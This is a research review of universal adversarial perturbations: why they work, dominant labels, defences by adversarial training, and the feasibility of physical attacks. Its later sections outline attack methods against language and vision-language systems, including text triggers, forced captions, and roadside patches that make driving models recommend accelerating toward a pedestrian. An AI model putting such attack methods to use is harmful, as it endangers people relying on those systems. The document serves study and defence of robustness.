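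Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature with a method they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. On ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, they found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined. In normally trained networks, the average tended to be negative, even within the subspaces where the boundary lies closest to the image. Curvature in those subspaces was much larger than in random ones, which agrees with the 2017 paper. The negative average fits poorly with that paper's explanation but does not refute it, because the theorem needs positive curvature only in a small subspace common to most images. Paiton and colleagues computed a separate subspace for each image, so they did not test that condition.

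Neither theorem explains why training should produce common directions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) gives a partial answer for two-layer networks. It proves that, in certain settings, gradient training leads to a network in which the same small perturbation flips the output for every example in the dataset, even when there is a robust network that classifies the same data correctly. The cause is a known tendency of gradient training to maximize the margin, the gap by which the network gets its training examples right. The proof does not cover deep image classifiers.

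### Dominant labels

The geometry described so far does not determine which labels the perturbed images receive. To examine this on GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with a point for each label and an arrow from one label to another if the perturbation moved most images of the first label to the second. The graph had separate components, and within each component most of the arrows led to a single label, which they called dominant. The algorithm does not target any label, so the researchers suggested, but did not test, that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach.

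Stronger attacks make the pattern more extreme. With the FG-UAP method, Ye and colleagues moved 82 percent of images on GoogLeNet to one label, brain coral. The same label took 93 percent on VGG-16 and VGG-19, but the top label on AlexNet took only 35 percent. When they fed a perturbation to its network without a photograph, all nine networks they tried gave it the most common label among perturbed images.

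Vadillo and colleagues tested the large-regions idea on their speech network, which has twelve labels. They ran a version of the 2016 algorithm ten times, and in nine of the runs most wrong answers were "left" or "unknown". They then drew a million random inputs from the whole input space, and the network labelled every one "silence", which was never a dominant label. So, at least for this network, the size of a label's region in the whole space does not explain its dominance. Random inputs sound nothing like speech, though, so "left" and "unknown" might still occupy large regions close to real recordings.

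Their own explanation is that the network is more sensitive to the patterns of some labels than of others. While the algorithm ran, the fooling rate rose together with the network's confidence that the perturbation itself belonged to the dominant label (the average correlation was 0.79 in the first pass). So they searched, without using recordings, for short perturbations that the network would assign to a chosen label with high confidence. Perturbations made for "left" and "unknown" had the highest mean fooling rates, 33 and 30 percent, compared with 17 to 26 percent for the other ten labels.

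The attack does not depend on any single label. When Vadillo and colleagues prevented the algorithm from moving toward "left", "unknown" became the dominant label in nine runs out of ten. When they blocked both, "up", "right" and "go" became dominant, and the mean fooling rate fell only from 38 to 34 percent.

This explanation fits the geometric one. Each of the top 50 singular directions of the DeepFool perturbations also works as a universal perturbation for the speech network. For 62 percent of these directions, "left" and "unknown" together made up more than 80 percent of the wrong answers. So the subspace that contains the normals points mostly towards the dominant labels, and the normals lean to one side, as they must for a high fooling rate if the boundaries are flat.

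Ye and colleagues offer another explanation, based on neural collapse. Late in training, the features of images with the same label bunch together, so a perturbation that makes the network misclassify one of these images should do the same to the others. In support, they found that one image per label worked almost as well as fifty. But the 32 images that were enough for GoogLeNet cover at most 32 of the 1,000 labels, so similarity within labels cannot explain why the perturbation works on images with other labels.

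### Whether the perturbation contains features of its own

Jetley and colleagues repeated the curvature analysis separately for each label. They found directions that raise the score for one label whatever the starting picture. Adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network label it "frog", and so did subtracting the pattern. Changing pictures along directions of negative curvature made the network stop assigning the label, and changing them along flat directions had almost no effect.

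They then tested whether the network needs these directions to classify images. They kept only the components of the test images along the most curved directions. In many cases, a small number of these directions preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat directions did not. The network is thus vulnerable along the directions it uses to classify.

If so, removing the directions should reduce accuracy, and it did. Shrinking pictures to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.8 to 48.1 percent. Existing DeepFool perturbations then fooled only 42 percent of the pictures, but making them ten times longer raised the rate to 88 percent.

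Jetley and colleagues also found that the top singular directions of DeepFool perturbations preserve accuracy much as the most curved directions do. The flat and curved accounts therefore seem to involve similar directions and differ mainly on why a step along them works for so many images.

A third group explained the effect without using decision boundaries. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the 1,000 scores that VGG-19 gives to a picture, to a perturbation and to the two added together. With a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the picture. They concluded that the perturbation contains the features and the picture acts as noise. With an image-specific perturbation,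 the scores for the sum still correlated more strongly with those for the picture, although the label changed.

The effect was weaker for universal perturbations that don't target a particular label, the kind in the 2016 paper. The main demonstration also uses a single picture, with others in a supplement. But the idea led to a working attack. If pictures act only as background noise, any pictures should work for building a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues used unrelated pictures to build targeted perturbations that performed about as well as those built from the original training images.

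Zhang and colleagues present their explanation as an alternative to curvature because it does not depend on the shape of the boundary, but the two explanations are compatible. A direction that raises one label's score on almost every picture functions as a feature for the network, and it is also a direction in which many boundaries are close. Zhang and colleagues say that the class-specific directions of Jetley and colleagues fit their view. The results on dominant labels fit it too, because the networks gave the perturbation alone the same label as most perturbed inputs.

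The work of Jetley and colleagues is in more tension with *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), in which Park, Wei and colleagues measured how much useful information a universal perturbation contains. They used ResNet-18 and a version of ImageNet with ten broad labels. They gave each training picture a random new label and added a perturbation aimed at that label, so that only the perturbation had any connection with the label. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones.

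The new network classified 74.5 percent of the ordinary pictures correctly with image-specific perturbations but only 23.2 percent with universal ones, where guessing would give 10 percent. Accuracy had already fallen to 34.3 percent when each perturbation had to work on 16 pictures. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. This does not contradict the earlier transfer results, because Park and colleagues counted a transfer only if the second network gave the intended label, which is a stricter test than the fooling rate in the 2016 paper.

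The universal perturbations looked more meaningful to people than the image-specific ones did. When magnified, they showed shapes like birds or the heads of dogs, and the patches that most resembled the target label had the most effect on the network. The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them sideways, while the effect of image-specific perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues see this as consistent with the finding that the perturbation's features dominate the image's features.

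Universal perturbations may exploit the directions that networks use to classify, even though a network that learned from them reached only 23.2 percent. That result is compatible with the one from Jetley and colleagues, who preserved accuracy by keeping many directions at once. A universal perturbation is one fixed mixture of directions, and a network can learn to recognize that mixture without learning what each direction contributes on ordinary pictures.

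## Retraining as a defence, and how the field received the paper

If a network is weak along certain directions, an obvious remedy is to train it on correctly labelled pictures shifted along those directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in the version of their paper published at CVPR, but not in the version they posted in October 2016.

The researchers tested retraining on VGG-F, the 2014 network with the highest fooling rate in their tests, 93.7 percent. They computed ten universal perturbations for it and trained it for five more epochs, or passes through the training set. Each training image had a 50 percent chance of receiving one of the ten perturbations. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest multiple that changed the network's label, because adding it at full strength led to more overfitting.

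Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then ran the whole algorithm again on the retrained network, with the usual ℓ∞ bound of 10. The new perturbation fooled 76.2 percent of the validation images. A second round, with ten new patterns and five more epochs, gave 80.0 percent, and their conference poster lists 79 percent for a third. The network also made slightly more mistakes on unaltered images after retraining.

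On the poster they blamed the diversity of universal perturbations, because a network that has learned to resist ten patterns can still be fooled by an eleventh. The five nearly perpendicular patterns they found for GoogLeNet make this plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of diversity from that of weak training. They did not report how often the ten training patterns still fooled the retrained network, so it is unclear whether it had learned to resist even those. The scaling also made the training easier than the test. At full strength a pattern fooled more than nine images in ten, so a smaller multiple was enough for most images, and the network trained mostly on those weaker versions.

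Another limitation of a fixed pool is that the patterns stay the same while the network changes, so after a while they may no longer be the most damaging ones. Zhang and colleagues say in their 2021 survey that a network trained this way should be expected to resist only the patterns it has seen. The alternative is to compute new perturbations throughout training, but the original algorithm took hours to produce one.

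### A faster attack and a moving target

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, made this affordable by replacing the DeepFool loop. They looked for the perturbation v that maximizes the network's average training loss:

maximize (1/N) Σ min(ℓ(xᵢ + v), β), subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the loss on one image, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. This loss has no upper limit, so the cap β prevents a perturbation from scoring well by making the network extremely wrong about a single image without affecting the rest. The attack takes a small batch of images, shifts v in the direction that raises their average loss, projects v back into the allowed ball and moves on to the next batch.

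Shafahi and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient methods, unlike the original loop, are guaranteed to converge if the step size decreases over time. For a function as irregular as a network's loss, such guarantees cover at most convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best perturbation. The guarantee also doesn't cover the attack they used for most of their results, which keeps only the sign of the gradient and takes steps of size 1. On CIFAR-10, that attack cut a network's accuracy from 95.2 to 13.8 percent, while plain stochastic gradient steps cut it to 42.6 percent.

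In tests by Shafahi and colleagues, the gradient attack was much faster than the DeepFool loop and reduced accuracy further. Both attacks used the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures, ten passes and an ℓ∞ bound of 10. On GoogLeNet, the loop reduced accuracy from 69.7 to 40.7 percent in 9,856 seconds, and the gradient attack reduced it to 19.8 percent in 482 seconds. On VGG-16, the loop reduced accuracy from 70.9 to 36.0 percent, and the gradient attack reduced it to 22.5 percent in about a sixth of the time. These figures are for accuracy, not the fooling rate.

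Universal adversarial training puts this attack inside the training of the network. It solves

min over w, max over v, of (1/N) Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ + v), with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

where w stands for the network's weights. The procedure keeps a single v for the whole of training. For each batch it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, then adjusts v to raise it again. This doubles the cost of ordinary training. A cheaper variant calculates both adjustments in one step and costs almost nothing extra.

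The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered images and on images with a universal perturbation computed for the finished network. The ℓ∞ bound was 8 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.

| Network and data | Training | Unaltered | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| | image-specific perturbations | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| | universal | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| | universal, cheaper variant | 93.5 | 86.1 |
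| AlexNet, ImageNet | ordinary | 56.4 | 3.9 |
| | universal | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| | universal, cheaper variant | 48.4 | 28.3 |

A universal perturbation now lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 7.5 points instead of 52.5, but the network is 6.9 points worse on ordinary pictures. The result also weakens the explanation on the 2017 poster. Many different universal perturbations may exist for any one network, but training against one at a time was enough to resist newly computed ones, as long as the pattern kept changing. The comparison with VGG-F is imperfect, because this AlexNet trained against v from the start, for 90 epochs, while VGG-F had only five epochs of retraining.

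The protection is narrow, since the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 17.2 percent when an attacker computed a separate perturbation for each picture. Training on image-specific perturbations protects against both kinds of attack, because an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image could choose the universal one every time. But Shafahi and colleagues knew of no ImageNet network that could withstand image-specific perturbations as large as 10.

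### One perturbation for several images

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2019), doubted that a single pattern, updated one step at a time, could keep up with a changing network. Their doubt may be overstated for the best version of universal training. Each of its steps is as large as the bound on the perturbation v, so any pixel value in v can move from one extreme to the other within two batches.

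Their own method computes new perturbations for every batch. It splits the batch into groups of s images and takes a few gradient steps to find one perturbation for each group. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training, where every image gets its own. As s grows, each perturbation has to work on more images and can do less harm to any one of them, which gives a chain of inequalities for the average loss:

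unaltered ≤ universal ≤ shared by s images ≤ image-specific

Training on image-specific perturbations prepares a network for a stronger attack than a universal one, and makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. Perturbations shared across images are closer to the real threat and take no more computation to produce.

Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ∞ size at which a universal perturbation makes a network misclassify 75 percent of pictures. On CIFAR-10, that size was 14.9 for an ordinary network with 93.3 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures. Shared training raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 if accuracy could fall to 90 percent. On a 200-label part of ImageNet, the size rose from 8.4 to 25.6, which is plainly visible, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 77.6 to 72.7 percent.

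They also retested the 2017 defence on CIFAR-10. At the same accuracy on unaltered pictures, it gave less protection than every form of adversarial training they tried, including the ordinary kind, and one epoch took 3,118 seconds instead of 189. A 2018 method by Perolat and colleagues, which adds new patterns to the pool during training, also did worse than adversarial training, so enlarging the pool is apparently not enough.

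Shared training can weaken protection against image-specific perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues tested it on street scenes, with a network that labels every pixel as road, pedestrian and so on. The attacker wanted the network to output one particular false scene. With shared training, a universal perturbation had to reach a size of 111.7 to succeed, compared with 62.5 under ordinary adversarial training. An image-specific perturbation needed a size of only 5.9 with shared training, compared with 11 under ordinary adversarial training. The researchers' explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can erase edges already in the picture, while a universal one can only add structure, because the attacker doesn't know the picture in advance. This agrees with the idea that universal perturbations act as features in their own right.

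Other researchers put a filter in front of the network instead of changing the network itself. Akhtar, Liu and Mian, for example, trained a second network in 2018 to remove the perturbation from the picture. Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues object that an attacker who knows about the filter can design a perturbation to get past both networks.

A long record supports the objection. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. It names adversarial training among the most promising approaches, along with formal verification and randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. All three reduce accuracy or take more computing time, and NIST treats the trade-off between robustness and accuracy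 as inherent. Universal and shared training lessen these drawbacks by defending against less. Neither removes them on ImageNet-sized problems, although shared training achieved a modest gain, from 8.4 to 15.0, without losing accuracy.

### What surveys credited the paper with

The field recognised the paper quickly. Akhtar and Mian (2018) used universal perturbations in the opening illustration of *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, the first comprehensive survey of the subject. They credited Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with showing that such perturbations exist, and called their effect on networks "catastrophic".

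In their 2021 follow-up survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues counted the paper among the most influential attacks from before 2018. By 2021, more than 3,000 further papers on adversarial attacks and defences had appeared. Akhtar and Mian had called the perturbations hardly perceptible in 2018, but in the follow-up Akhtar and colleagues wrote that a distortion of 4 percent is often slightly visible. They also suggested the name "(δ, η)-universal", with η for the norm bound, because a perturbation is universal only relative to a chosen size and fooling rate.

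NIST devotes a paragraph to the paper under universal evasion attacks. It singles out the transfer of perturbations between networks, which it takes as a sign that different models learn similar decision boundaries. So the surveys credit the paper mostly with discovering and defining universal perturbations, and less with the algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues call the "vanilla" attack.

### Other kinds of data

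The paper's definition carries over easily to sound, because a recording is also a list of numbers. According to the 2021 survey, two groups used close variants of the original loop in 2019 to build universal perturbations for speech systems. Another group later simulated the acoustics of a room, so that the perturbation would still work after travelling through the air.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, 2017) applied the attack to street scenes. A network that labels every pixel has no single label to change, so the attack succeeds when it produces an output the attacker chose. One barely visible pattern made the network output nearly the same false scene for any input. Another removed all the pedestrians from the output and left most of the rest unchanged. The second is more worrying because its output still looks plausible.

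The method needed a larger change to work on text, since nobody can add a faint pattern to a sentence. A 2019 team that included Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard used a fixed sequence of words that lowers a classifier's accuracy when added to any sentence. Wallace and colleagues used similar sequences, which they called universal triggers, to push a language system towards a chosen output. These attacks drop the norm bound, and so also the claim that people will not notice the change. Zhang and colleagues remark that the added words usually make no sense and are easy to spot, although a later group generated more natural phrases.

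### Newer systems

Recent work still uses the name "universal adversarial perturbation" but often drops one of the original conditions. *CaptionFool* (2026) describes an attack on BLIP, a transformer-based model that writes captions for pictures. The attacker has full access to the model and uses 20 photographs to compute a pattern that makes it produce a chosen caption. The pattern covers only 7 of the 577 patches the model divides a picture into, but the changes within those patches can be any size. The attack succeeded 94 to 96 percent of the time, on test sets of only 50 pictures. Forcing a chosen caption is much harder than changing a label, so in that respect the result is stronger than the 2016 one, though it is weaker in not limiting the size of the changes within the patches.

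Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that take images of the road and recommend an action in words. In a driving simulator, they placed a printed-looking patch on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk or on a billboard beside a highway. At the crosswalk, the patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian was crossing. Designing a patch for one model took about 6,000 queries and no access to the model's internals.

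At the crosswalk, patches designed for one model produced the unsafe recommendation in 72 to 84 percent of video frames on that model and in 58 to 72 percent on the other two. A single patch designed for all three succeeded in 64 to 70 percent. Combining the models' answers still left success rates of 58 to 64 percent.

These rates are rough measures of the patch's effect. Each comes from five simulated drives per scenario, with 8 to 12 frames per drive, and includes any unsafe recommendations the model would have made without a patch. Fernandez and colleagues also use "universal" differently, to mean that a patch works on several models. They tested theirs in two staged scenes, whereas the 2016 perturbation had to work on 50,000 different photographs.

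The later attack closest to the original algorithm targets radio receivers. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, studied a network that recognizes which of 11 modulation schemes a signal uses. A precomputed pattern is useful here because a jammer that attacked signals individually would have to decode each one and compute a perturbation instantly. They kept the original loop but replaced DeepFool with a simpler gradient method, and computed each pattern from 50 signals.

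Their defence passes the network's features to a second classifier, which rejects a signal if no label scores high enough. They set the threshold so that it also rejects 10 percent of the clean signals it would have classified correctly. Over ten trials on 5,490 signals, the system was almost 20 points more accurate than the undefended network when the perturbation was as strong as the background noise. The result is more convincing than many because they designed the attack with full knowledge of the defence. But a perturbation of that strength has about 30 percent of the signal's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4 percent for the pictures in 2016. It is still no stronger than the noise, which is what matters for hiding a jammer.

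### Whether an attacker could use it

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that universal perturbations are a danger to classifiers in hostile environments and relatively straightforward for adversaries to use. An attacker needs a model to compute the pattern on, some images, and a way to add the pattern to the input. Since 2016, the need for images has almost disappeared, and a substitute model often works, though less well than the target. Adding the pattern to the input is harder than meeting the other two requirements.

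The paper's evidence on this point is the four mobile-phone photographs, but the researchers added the pattern digitally after the photographs were taken. Someone who can edit a file before it reaches the classifier can usually compute a perturbation for that file, which is smaller and more reliable than a universal one. A universal perturbation is most useful to an attacker who cannot see the input in advance or has no time to compute one for it, as with a live camera.

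Physical tests have come closer to that case. Researchers had already fooled a phone's classifier with printed pictures, but they used a separate perturbation for each picture. In 2019, Li, Schmidt and Kolter put a mostly transparent sticker on the camera, which adds roughly the same pattern to every picture it takes. Mummadi and colleagues cite this as the reason to take universal perturbations seriously as a physical threat. The attack requires access to the camera, and a sticker can produce only a limited range of patterns, so it may not reach the high fooling rates achieved on digital pictures.

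The paper also suggested that such attacks would be hard to detect because the perturbations are small. This is true for a single picture, but people would notice if a camera system suddenly gave most objects the same few labels. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point and describe later perturbations that affect only chosen classes, so the system seems to work normally on the others.

There is little evidence from deployed systems. NIST notes that many evasion attacks have been demonstrated only in research settings, and the real cases it describes mostly involve cruder methods. People trying to get past the ID.me face recognition service used masks, deepfakes and wigs. In a study of a commercial phishing page detector, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using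 optimization. NIST lists one universal attack on a commercial product, Cylance's malware detector, but it was a demonstration by researchers and led to no known attacks by criminals.
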